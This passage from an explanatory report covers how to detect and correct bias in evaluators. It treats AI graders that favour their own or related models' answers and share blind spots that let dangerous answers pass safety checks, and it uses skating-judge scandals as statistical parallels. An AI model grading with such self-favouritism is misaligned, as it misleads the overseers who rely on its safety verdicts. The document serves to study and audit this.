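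A grader's scores may also depend on which company is named as the evaluated model's maker. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested models' estimates of the chance that large language models will lead to human-level general AI by 2035, using prompts that tagged an AI company. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the company was Anthropic. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower for Google. These were forecasts rather than safety grades, but an auditor could test graders in the same way by swapping company names in safety transcripts.

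Automated graders are the easiest evaluators to audit because the auditor can run them thousands of times on chosen inputs. A grader has no memory of earlier runs, so the auditor can give it the same transcript twice with one detail changed, which a human would notice. Every grader can also score every item, so the auditor can create as much overlap between graders as the budget allows. The auditor only has to keep the model version and grading instructions fixed.

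### A regression for self-bias and family bias

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral each answer 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained human raters scored each answer for completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source text. The nine models then graded all the answers with the same rubric.

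The regression is a version of the general favouritism regression, with human scores as the yardstick:

grader's score = leniency + *b* × human score + *γ* × own + *λ* × family + dimension + error

- Leniency is a constant for each grader.
- The slope *b* is the grader's sensitivity to quality, meaning how much its score rises when the human score rises by one point.
- "Own" is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so *γ* is the self-bias.
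- "Family" is 1 if a different model from the grader's family wrote the answer, so *λ* is the family bias.
- Each dimension has its own constant, in case graders are, say, harsher than humans on conciseness.

In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' illustration, *b* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If the grader and a rival both write answers that humans score at 0.5, the grader scores its own answer at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the rival's at 0.40. The table extends the example to answers of unequal quality.

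| Human score, own answer | Human score, rival's answer | Grader's score, own answer | Grader's score, rival's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The self-bias is 0.25 in every row, but an auditor who looked only at the grader's scores would estimate it at almost zero in the first row and twice its true size in the last.

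Subtracting the human score from the grader's score isn't enough either, because that assumes a slope of 1 between the two. An unbiased grader with a slope of 0.8 would give 0.72 to its own answer that humans scored 0.9, and 0.40 to a rival's answer that humans scored 0.5. These scores are 0.18 and 0.10 below the human ones, so the grader would seem to be biased against itself by 0.08.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost none. Llama 3 8B had negative self-bias, especially on faithfulness, where it marked down its own answers even though human raters saw little difference between models. GPT and Claude graders also favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not.

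Spiliopoulou and colleagues called an estimate significant if its 90% confidence interval excluded zero. With nine graders, about one would pass that test by chance. But their main results held up when they controlled for answer length, dropped the weakest models, or replaced human scores with scores from other model families.

Many of the biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Biases of this size can still reorder models, because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. If two models should score 0.95 and 0.94, a bias of 0.02 in favour of the second puts it first.

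The human ratings used as the benchmark were noisy. All three raters agreed on 81% of scores, but Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28, partly because most answers got high marks. If noisy ratings miss some of the real difference in quality between a grader's own answers and other models' answers, the missed part will appear in the regression as self-bias.

### Self-bias in 2026 models

Those nine models are now old. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones on 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The main measure is

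rank bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the answer's own author

If the other graders place a model's answer fifth on average and the model itself places it third, the model's rank bias is 2. All eight graders had a positive rank bias, averaging 1.22 places. The table compares rank bias with two other measures. Score bias is the grader's score for its own answer minus the other graders' average score for it, with scores ranging from 0 to 5. The win rate is how often the grader ranked its own answer above a rival's.

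| Grader | Rank bias | Score bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

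A high win rate can reflect either bias or quality. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the graders as a group also ranked them best. Score bias also depends on how lenient a grader is. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above nearly all the other models' answers, yet scored them lower than the other graders did, probably because it was strict with every answer. Rank bias avoids both problems, since strict and generous graders must assign the same eight ranks.

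At least some of the graders must be overrating their own answers. The true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5, but the win rates in the table imply that graders placed their own answers at 3.4 on average. Any one grader could be right about its own answers while the others undervalue them, but this can't be true of all eight. We can't identify which graders overrate themselves from the rankings alone, and Ansari and colleagues had not completed their review by physicians, so there are no human judgments to compare against.

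The two models in each family ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did. This figure includes each grader's ranking of its own answers, so it does not isolate family bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) provides separate evidence of family bias in graders that assess images and text together. Among four Qwen-based models, it found a positive preference in nine of the 12 possible pairings of one model as grader and another as author.

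Self-bias also depends on the task. When the same eight models played doctors in simulated consultations, the average rank bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. An auditor therefore can't apply an estimate from medical questions to safety transcripts.

### How the choice of yardstick changes the answer

Human ratings are expensive, so several methods use other AI models as the yardstick. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

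DBG score = share of comparisons the grader awards to itself − share the gold judgement awards to it

A judge model's DBG score is the share of comparisons it awards itself minus the share awarded to it by a gold judgement, which is the combined verdict of three models from other families. In one test against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of comparisons and the gold judgement awarded it 54.5%, giving a DBG score of −2.2 percentage points. The score therefore showed no self-favouritism, although Qwen awarded itself slightly more than the 50.0% that Llama awarded it. In a check on 100 comparisons, the gold judgement matched human annotators 74% of the time, so it is a rough guide to the quality of any single answer.

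Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality differences before the grader made its choice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers from 20 other models. Two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders:

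self-bias = share of pairs where the grader picks its own answer both times − baseline

A grader's self-bias is how often it picks its own answer whichever order the two answers appear in, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often it picks a designated answer in both orders when two other models wrote the pair. This corrects for graders whose choices depend on the order, since they rarely pick any answer twice. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-bias was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had a self-bias close to zero.

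A result near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a grader is fair. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer both times in only 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline was also 0.7%. It seems to have chosen mostly by position.

The baseline probably does not remove a grader's general preference for a certain style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each answer in a baseline pair takes a turn as the designated one, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs in which the grader chooses consistently, whatever style it prefers. A grader that prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers would still appear to favour itself.

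The methods would disagree most about tastes that AI models share but people don't.

| Method | Yardstick | Would it detect an overrated style that all AI graders like? |
|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Human raters | Yes |
| DBG score | Three other AI models | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Two other AI models, used to match answers | No |
| Ansari and colleagues | The other graders on the panel | No |

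AI graders may overrate long answers. In Ansari and colleagues' data, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. If one model writes the longest answers and humans don't value the extra length, comparing its grades with human grades will show that it overrates its own answers. Comparing them with other AI graders' grades will not, because those graders overrate its answers just as much. However, the comparison with human grades would count this as self-bias even if the model would reward anyone's long answers equally. Adding a term for length to the regression helps to separate self-bias from a general preference for long answers.

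An AI model used as a reference for answer quality can also be related to the models being tested. Yang and colleagues used Google's Gemini as the reference when testing Google's Gemma models. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the answers matched with them as equals are actually better, and the estimates of Gemma's self-bias are too low.

### Separating a better answer from a biased grader

A grader may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Researchers can test this with questions whose answers can be verified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. They focused on cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

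When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. Qwen2.5-72B's answer to a mathematics problem was correct 97% of the time when it chose that answer over a rival's. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Larger models were generally more likely to make this error, whereas Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models had lower DBG scores.

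Both findings can be true, as a formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, makes clear:

bias = *L* × *p* − *W* × *r*

where *L* is the share of comparisons the grader should lose, *p* is how often it picks itself in those, *W* is the share it should win, and *r* is how often it wrongly rejects itself. Take a strong grader that should lose 10% of comparisons, picks itself in 86% of those and wrongly rejects itself in 3% of the rest. Its overall bias is 0.086 − 0.027, or about 6 points. A weak grader that should lose 70%, picks itself in half of them and wrongly rejects itself in 20% of the rest has a bias of 0.35 − 0.06, or 29 points. The strong grader is less biased overall but worse at catching its own mistakes. For a safety audit *p* is probably the more important number, because the cases that matter are the ones where the model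 did something dangerous.

Even a high *p* doesn't prove favouritism, since questions a model gets wrong are also hard for it to grade. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the grader's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader chose that answer just as often, the cause was the difficulty of grading the question, not self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control. On general instructions, self-preference in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 37.6 percentage points to 4.9. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B it fell less, from 22.3 to 11.9.

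This is the strongest evidence that early studies exaggerated self-bias, although most of the graders were small or are now outdated. A confused grader still evaluates safety poorly, but its errors should affect every developer equally.

Paraphrasing a grader's answers tests whether it favours them for their style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced just two words in a grader's answer with synonyms. Graders were then less likely to recognise their own text or to choose their own wrong answers. Human raters considered the original and altered versions equally good, so a drop in quality can't explain the change.

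Next, Mahbub and Feng had each grader rewrite its rival's answer in the grader's own style. The bias grew, although removing the difference in style should have reduced it further. This was apparently because the grader now chose the answer it agreed with. Having a neutral model do the rewriting may work better. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 restyle both answers, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%.

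Hiding the author's name did not reduce the bias when Ansari and colleagues tested it on 200 of the medical questions. The average rank bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the graders were evidently responding to the text rather than the name.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-bias without using any text the models had written. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a common list of 200, then graded their own and one another's sets on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher marks on average. After adjusting for each grader's leniency and the quality of each model's choices, and excluding two graders that gave almost everything the same marks, they found an average self-bias of 0.003 points.

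Opposite biases in different graders can average out to near zero, and self-bias did vary considerably between graders. Still, the result fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that much of the bias comes from wording.

Chae and colleagues found that labels affected graders' scores even when style could not. They told graders that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, regardless of who had chosen it. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the first label. That label also raised overall scores for research proposals by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Grading instructions should therefore never tell a grader that it is assessing its own work.

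A grader may be right to value a style that humans undervalue. An auditor can have a neutral model rewrite all the answers in one style, then ask the grader and human experts to score the originals and the rewrites. If the grader scores its own original answers higher than the experts do, but not the rewritten ones, the disagreement is about style. Whether good style deserves credit is a matter of judgement, but style should rarely affect a verdict on whether an answer is dangerous.

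### Preference leakage and shared errors

A grader can have a connection to another company's model even if the two companies share no staff, money or ownership, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how, when the model that wrote the training text is related to the grader, the trained model picks up habits that the grader scores highly, and its scores rise. In the earlier simulation of two companies that sell training data, GPT-4o judged the model trained on GPT-4o's answers more favourably than Claude did.

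The register of connections needs a column for the source of each model's training data. Developers may not disclose this, but the auditor can look for signs of it in the scores. If a grader from model family A overrates a supposedly unrelated model and other graders don't, that model may have been trained on outputs from family A.

Shared errors are a problem even if the grader has no preference at all. A dangerous answer gets through when the model fails to see the danger and the grader fails too. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the probability of this. If each fails with probability *p* and their failures have a correlation of *ρ*, then

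P(both fail) = *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20%, a dangerous answer gets through 4% of the time if the failures are independent and 13% of the time if their correlation is 0.56.

Correlations of that size do occur. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which agreed on the same wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers. Although three different companies built them, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three are worth

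3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent graders

The graders did no better on 300 safety comparisons, where the correlation was 0.60. Individual graders averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate.

More graders of the same kind add little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data and estimated that together they were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel was still more accurate than any single grader. Kohli's panel of nine classified 72.0% of sentence pairs correctly, barely more than the 71.8% its best member managed alone. Nine graders with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

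Ghanem and Al-Bander's model explains why such panels stop improving. If 10% of dangerous answers fall into a blind spot shared by a whole family of graders, and each grader independently misses 20% of the rest, then one grader misses 28% of dangerous answers, two together miss 13.6% and five miss 10.03%. Adding more graders from that family can't bring the miss rate below 10%. But if an unrelated grader also misses 28%, and its errors are independent of the first family's, pairing it with one grader from that family would lower the miss rate to 7.8%. In practice, unrelated graders tend to struggle with the same hard cases, so the real benefit will be smaller.

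Mixing strong and weak graders is one way to make a panel's errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* combined six leading models with five small open ones. On the safety comparisons, this panel was equivalent to 3.1 independent graders, and its majority vote was right 71% of the time. But on general comparisons, the three leading models did better alone (93.3% against 91.5%) because the small models made many more mistakes.

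Shared errors can also create false findings of favouritism. If ten graders each vote on 100 pairs of answers, an auditor might treat the 1,000 votes as independent observations. In up to 28% of the test panels in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, counting votes this way made one system look significantly better, while a test with one observation per pair did not. The auditor should instead average the graders' votes on each pair and treat each average as one observation.

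### Correcting the scores

The simplest remedy is not to let graders score models from a developer they are connected to. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one model family for grading only, or using a mixed panel and dropping the vote of any grader related to the model under test. Neither approach removes errors that the remaining graders share. Changing the graders' instructions can also help. Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and take the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-bias by an average of 31.5% among the models with a large bias.

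If a biased grader has already scored the answers, the auditor can subtract the estimated bias:

corrected score = grader's score − *γ* × own − *λ* × family

In the earlier example, the grader's own answer drops from 0.65 to 0.40, the same score as its rival's equally good answer. Dividing both by the slope of 0.8 returns them to the human score of 0.5. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend this correction only for new answers similar to those used to estimate the bias. The bias estimate is also uncertain. If *γ* is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.05, a corrected comparison between the grader and its rival has a standard error of at least 0.05, however many more answers the grader scores.

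Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the average of many automated scores:

estimate = average automated score on all items − average of (automated score − human score) on the labelled items

Suppose a grader gives 10,000 transcripts an average safety score of 0.82. Human experts score a random 200 of them, and on those the grader's scores are 0.07 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 0.75. If automated scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the differences from the human scores have one of 0.25, the standard error is approximately

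√(0.30² / 10,000 + 0.25² / 200) = 0.018

If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, the 200 human scores alone would give a standard error of 0.025. Matching the combined method's precision would take about 380 human scores, so the automated scores save nearly half the human scoring.

A single correction for all developers would leave the favouritism in place. Suppose half the transcripts come from models built by the grader's maker, and the grader overrates these by 0.12 and the rest by 0.02. Subtracting the average of 0.07 leaves scores for the maker's models 0.05 too high and all other scores 0.05 too low. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore advise splitting the labelled sample by whether the graded model belongs to the grader's family and by the dimension being scored. The auditor then calculates a separate correction for each group.

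The labelled items must be a random sample within each group. If experts label only the transcripts that the grader flagged, they will miss the dangerous ones it passed. The labels can also show which errors graders share and which voting rule works best. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used 100 labelled examples to choose between a plain majority vote and more elaborate rules. The plain majority vote won on all eight new sets of factual claims.

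Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an automated grader is no more capable than the model it assesses, no method of correcting its scores can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The newest models are therefore the hardest to grade with few human labels, especially for an auditor who must avoid graders from the developer's own model family.

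## How much evidence is enough to accuse an evaluator

An auditor can rerun an automated grader until chance hardly affects the results. People and organisations leave much shorter records, so a gap in their scores may be due to chance. A false accusation could end a career or close a small nonprofit, so before accusing anyone, the auditor should work out how large a record the test needs and how many honest evaluators it would flag.

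### How many scores a test needs

Suppose a figure-skating judge marks performances alongside eight colleagues, and measure marks in standard deviations of judges' marks for the same performance. The judge's own error then has a variance of 1, and the average of the eight colleagues has a variance of 1/8. Over *n* performances, the average gap between the judge and the colleagues has a standard error of

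SE = √(1 + 1/8) / √*n* ≈ 1.06/√*n*

An estimate is statistically significant when it reaches about twice its standard error. Skating judges' bias toward their own country's skaters, 0.45, reaches that point at about 22 performances, which matches the 20 to 25 that Zitzewitz gives.

A record of 22 performances would still miss the bias half the time, because chance is as likely to push the estimate below the cut-off as above it. To detect the bias 80% of the time, it must be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the cut-off and 0.84 as a margin for bad luck. If *b* is the bias and *k* is the number of other evaluators, the number of performances needed is

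*n* = 2.8² × (1 + 1/*k*) / *b*²

| Bias (standard deviations) | One other evaluator | Two others | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 78 | 59 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 295 | 221 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,178 | 883 |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of performances needed to detect it. Adding colleagues to compare the judge with helps less and less, because the judge's own marks remain noisy. Even with a perfect standard of comparison, detecting a bias of 0.45 would take 39 performances.

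These figures assume that the auditor already knows the judge's leniency. If the auditor has to estimate it from an equal number of unconnected performances, the requirement rises from 44 connected performances to 88 of each kind.

Few AI evaluators can have published that much. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted about 166 external evaluations in 75 system cards. An organisation that did a quarter of them would have about 41, and only some of those would concern a developer it was connected to or have another evaluator's score for comparison.

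Item-level scores help, because a single evaluation may contain hundreds of them. But the formula also assumes independent errors, and an evaluator who misreads one model's style may make the same mistake throughout the test. The formula for the effective number of judges also applies to items. If errors on the same model have a correlation of 0.05, 500 items from that model provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. With one other evaluator for comparison, the auditor could then reliably detect only a bias of 0.9 standard deviations or more.

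Pooling models is a better use of the same effort. If the 500 items come from ten of the developer's models, 50 from each, they are worth about 145 independent items, and the smallest bias the auditor could reliably detect falls to 0.33. But pooling assumes that the evaluator favours all ten models equally. If the evaluator favours only the flagship model, the average bias across all ten is a tenth of the bias toward the flagship.

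### Why many suspects may be innocent

Suppose 10 of 200 evaluators are captured, and an auditor tests all 200 with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The test will flag about 8 of the 10 captured evaluators and 9.5 of the 190 innocent ones, so only about 46% of the flagged evaluators are captured. A flag alone would not meet even the standard of proof in most civil courts, where a claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not.

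The share of suspects who are guilty depends heavily on how common capture is. If 100 of the 200 evaluators were captured, 94% of the suspects would be guilty. Nobody knows the true proportion of captured AI evaluators, so the auditor should repeat the calculation with several values.

One remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 0.05 cut-off by the number of tests. With 200 evaluators, the test would flag only those with a p-value below 0.00025. The chance of flagging at least one innocent evaluator would be about 5%, but the test would catch only about two of the ten captured ones. Restoring 80% power would require 113 performances per evaluator instead of 44.

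The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged evaluators, say to 10%. With 200 evaluators, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.1 × 1/200, the second with 0.1 × 2/200, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that evaluator and all those before it.

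Another remedy is to retest the suspects on fresh data. The table gives approximate expected numbers, assuming 44 scores per evaluator and eight colleagues for comparison.

| Rule | Captured evaluators flagged (of 10) | Innocent evaluators flagged (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 8 | 9.5 |
| p < 0.05, then again on 44 new scores | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | 0.05 |

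Retesting works well because it collects more data, but only on the 17 or 18 evaluators who need it. After the retest, 93% of the remaining suspects are captured.

Fresh data also gives a fairer estimate of the bias. With 44 scores, an evaluator whose true bias is 0.2 will be flagged only if the estimate happens to exceed 0.31. If the auditor publishes that first estimate, it will overstate the bias by at least 50%.

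Retesting can clear evaluators who failed the first test by chance, but not those whose scores differ for a lasting, innocent reason. Suppose ten of the honest evaluators have rare expertise that makes them score one developer 0.45 standard deviations higher. They would fail both tests as often as the captured evaluators, and the share of captured evaluators among the final suspects would drop from 93% to 48%.

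The auditor must also count every test, including the ones that found nothing. An auditor who tries five definitions of "connected" on each of 200 evaluators has run 1,000 tests, not 200. This is another reason to settle the definition in advance, along with the cut-off.

Journalists at BuzzFeed News screened skating judges in this way. The project's code, *home country preference analysis* (2018), covers every major international competition from October 2016 to December 2017. The Comeback reports that the journalists studied over 200 judges and found that 27 of them, or 7.4%, consistently favoured compatriots. Those numbers are inconsistent, since 27 is 7.4% of about 365. If the cut-off was 5%, chance alone would flag about 10 out of 200 honest judges, or 18 out of 365. Some of the 27 were therefore probably biased, but we can't identify which ones from the total.

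### One in 342 million

Sometimes the p-value itself is wrong. Dutch courts convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders after an expert calculated a one in 342 million probability that she would be on duty for so many suspicious incidents by chance. A retrial cleared her in 2010.

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong recalculated the probability from the same data in *Elementary Statistics on Trial* and got one in 46. The expert had assumed that every innocent nurse was equally likely to experience an incident on a shift. Gill and colleagues let that likelihood vary between nurses because, for example, one nurse may work more of the shifts on which patients tend to deteriorate, or may be quicker to raise the alarm. At one in 46, about 22 in every 1,000 innocent nurses would have a record like de Berk's.

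An auditor who assumes that all honest evaluators are alike can make the same mistake. Suppose honest evaluators lean innocently towards or against particular developers, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 44 scores each and eight colleagues for comparison, the usual test would flag 22% of them instead of 5%. With 1,000 scores each, it would flag about 75%, because a large record makes even a harmless leaning statistically significant. The auditor should therefore measure how much leanings vary among unconnected evaluators and check whether the suspect's leaning is unusual compared with theirs.

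The expert also multiplied the p-values from three hospital wards. According to *Petition for a retrial of the Lucia de Berk case*, this error contributed a factor of about a thousand to the famous figure. The product of several p-values is not itself a p-value. Three p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.001, but three independent tests of an honest evaluator would give a product that small about 3% of the time. An auditor with separate results from scores, back-checks and planted flaws could make the same mistake. *Fisher's method* gives the correct combined p-value if the tests are independent.

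The court said it had dropped the calculation from its verdict, but Gill and colleagues point out that the verdict still relied on an intuition that the coincidence was "very improbable". Hearing a striking number may influence how someone interprets ambiguous evidence. If an audit leads to a search of an evaluator's emails, the people who read them should not know how suspicious the scores looked.

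### The 2026 Olympic ice dance final

At the Winter Olympics in February 2026, the French ice dancers Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron beat the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates by 1.43 points, 225.82 to 224.39. According to The Express Tribune (2026), fans accused the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, of rigging the result. The table shows how she and the American judge, Janis Engel, marked the free dance, the second of the two rounds.

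| Judge | French couple | American couple | French lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabouis (France) | 137.45 | 129.74 | 7.71 |
| Engel (United States) | 133.57 | 137.67 | −4.10 |

Five of the nine judges preferred the Americans, and the three besides Dabouis who preferred the French did so only narrowly (Altoona Mirror, 2026). Newsday (2026) reports that the Americans would have won without Dabouis's marks. The International Skating Union (ISU) replied that judges' marks normally vary, that its system has ways to limit the effect, and that it had "full confidence in the scores given".

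Removing only Dabouis's marks is a one-sided check, because Engel leaned the other way. A fairer check would remove both judges' marks and recalculate the result.

An analysis by Lev Akabas of Sportico, a sports business site, found that figure skating judges at the Winter Olympics normally favoured compatriots. They gave them an average of 1.93 extra points in short programmes and 3.34 in long ones. Sauertieg's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics* reports that 49 of the 59 judges who marked compatriots were more generous to them than to other skaters. If each judge had been equally likely to favour or disfavour compatriots, the chance of such a lopsided split would be less than one in a million.

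The same analysis covered 100 routines that had a compatriot on the panel. On a panel of nine, an unbiased compatriot should give the highest mark about 11 times in 100 and the lowest about as often. The compatriots gave the highest mark 27 times and the lowest twice.

This is strong evidence that the system as a whole is biased, whether from patriotism, shared taste or pressure from national federations. But it reveals little about why any one judge favoured a compatriot. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a given judge has made a secret deal, and that a judge with a deal always favours the compatriot. Even if judges without a deal do so only 83% of the time (49 out of 59), learning that this judge did so raises the probability of a deal from 5% to just 6%.

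The size of the lean could be more informative, but Dabouis's mark for the French couple was not extreme. It was the second-highest on the panel and 1.81 points above their official free-dance score of 135.64, so it was probably less generous than the average compatriot's mark in a long programme. Her mark for the Americans was more unusual, since no other judge gave them less than 130. The suspicion therefore rests mainly on her low mark for the French couple's rivals, which is hard to assess without knowing how often honest judges differ this much from their colleagues.

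Selection also makes the gap look more damning. People examined Dabouis's marks because the result was close and her compatriots won. Among 59 judges, chance alone would put the largest lean more than two standard deviations above the average.

An earlier competition provides some independent evidence. ISU's *Ice Dance* (2025) lists the official free-dance scores at the December 2025 Grand Prix Final as 131.68 for the Americans and 126.69 for the French, who had a fall. Newsday reports that Dabouis had the Americans only narrowly ahead. That was the couples' only other meeting, so critics could not have picked it from many, and her marks there make a one-off slip less likely. However, she may simply prefer this French couple's style. Her marks for other French couples, and for couples she has no reason to favour or fear, would be a better test of patriotism. Evidence of a deal would have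 to come from elsewhere, such as a returned favour or a message.

### What the skating union has accepted as proof

In 2018 the International Skating Union (ISU) suspended two Chinese judges for their marks at that year's Winter Olympics. Chen Weiguang was suspended for two years and banned from the 2022 Games, and Huang Feng was suspended for one year. Infobae's *ISU suspends Chinese judges* (2021) reports that the disciplinary panel treated the scores alone as proof of national bias, without using testimony from ISU officials or video of the event.

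Chen's mark for Jin Boyang in the men's free skate was 25 points above the panel's average, the largest boost any judge gave at those Games, according to BuzzFeed News' *Figure skating authorities suspend two Chinese judges*. She gave him the maximum of 3 for 11 of his 13 technical elements, while her colleagues generally gave between 0 and 2. Huang raised his compatriots' marks and lowered those of the pairs who won gold and bronze, according to NBC Sports' *Chinese figure skating judges banned for biased Olympic scoring*. The ISU had already warned him about similar marks at an event two months earlier.

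The panel asked whether each judge's marks consistently favoured a compatriot, and whether any colleague's marks supported them. It did not have to prove a bribe or an agreement, because the charge was bias. Chen and Huang argued that the rules did not mention national bias, but the ISU replied that the rules already prohibited bias "on any grounds".

The panel went further in Chen's case, concluding from her marks that she had obviously intended to put the Chinese skater first. But scores are weaker evidence of intent than of bias. Marks this far from everyone else's are hard to explain as honest error, but the panel did not estimate how often honest errors this large occur.

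It is also doubtful whether the ISU picked the right judges. Dumoulin and Mercier, in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, found that both were undoubtedly biased, but far from the only ones and not the worst. An auditor who punishes one AI evaluator should be able to show that others with equally suspicious records faced the same scrutiny. Otherwise, whoever chooses the cases can use a sound test to get rid of inconvenient evaluators.

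Other cases suggest what else can make a difference. ISU's *Disciplinary Decisions* lists them by date.

| Judge and year of decision | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ece Esen, 2018 | A folder with what looked like marks and placings prepared in advance | Six-month suspension |
| Akos Pethes, 2022 | Unusually high marks for compatriots | No finding of intentional bias |
| Douglas Williams, 2023 | High marks for three compatriots | Warning |
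| Yuri Balkov, 2025 | An alleged attempt to influence another judge, plus an analysis of marks | Exclusion for life |

Pethes admitted that his marks were out of line and blamed his inexperience in judging pairs. Sylvia's *Decisions of the ISU Disciplinary Commission*, a forum digest, reports that the commission found no proof of malice or bad faith. His explanation could be tested, because an inexperienced judge should misjudge pairs from every country, not only his own.

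Williams's marks were within the range the ISU normally allows. As forum members note in *Scoring bias at the national level*, the commission held that marks inside that range can still show bias. This makes statistical sense because small deviations in a consistent direction can be better evidence than one extreme mark. Williams had no previous warnings, and the commission did not find that he had systematically marked down his compatriots' rivals.

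The case against Balkov concerned a junior competition in 2024. gsk8's *Judge Yuri Balkov (UKR) banned*, a forum post that reproduces the ISU's announcement, quotes an analysis alleging that four countries had coordinated their marks. According to the analysis, this made honest judges look like the outliers and drew the attention of the officials who assess judges. The decision also refers to a "contacted Judge" and orders everyone to keep that judge's identity secret. The commission dismissed the complaint against three other judges, including Esen. At the hearing, Balkov denied any involvement (112.ua's *Judge Balkov has been permanently disqualified for attempting to influence the assessment* (2025)). The pattern in the marks was apparently not enough to convict all four, and Balkov was probably convicted because there was also direct evidence of an approach.

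### A graded response

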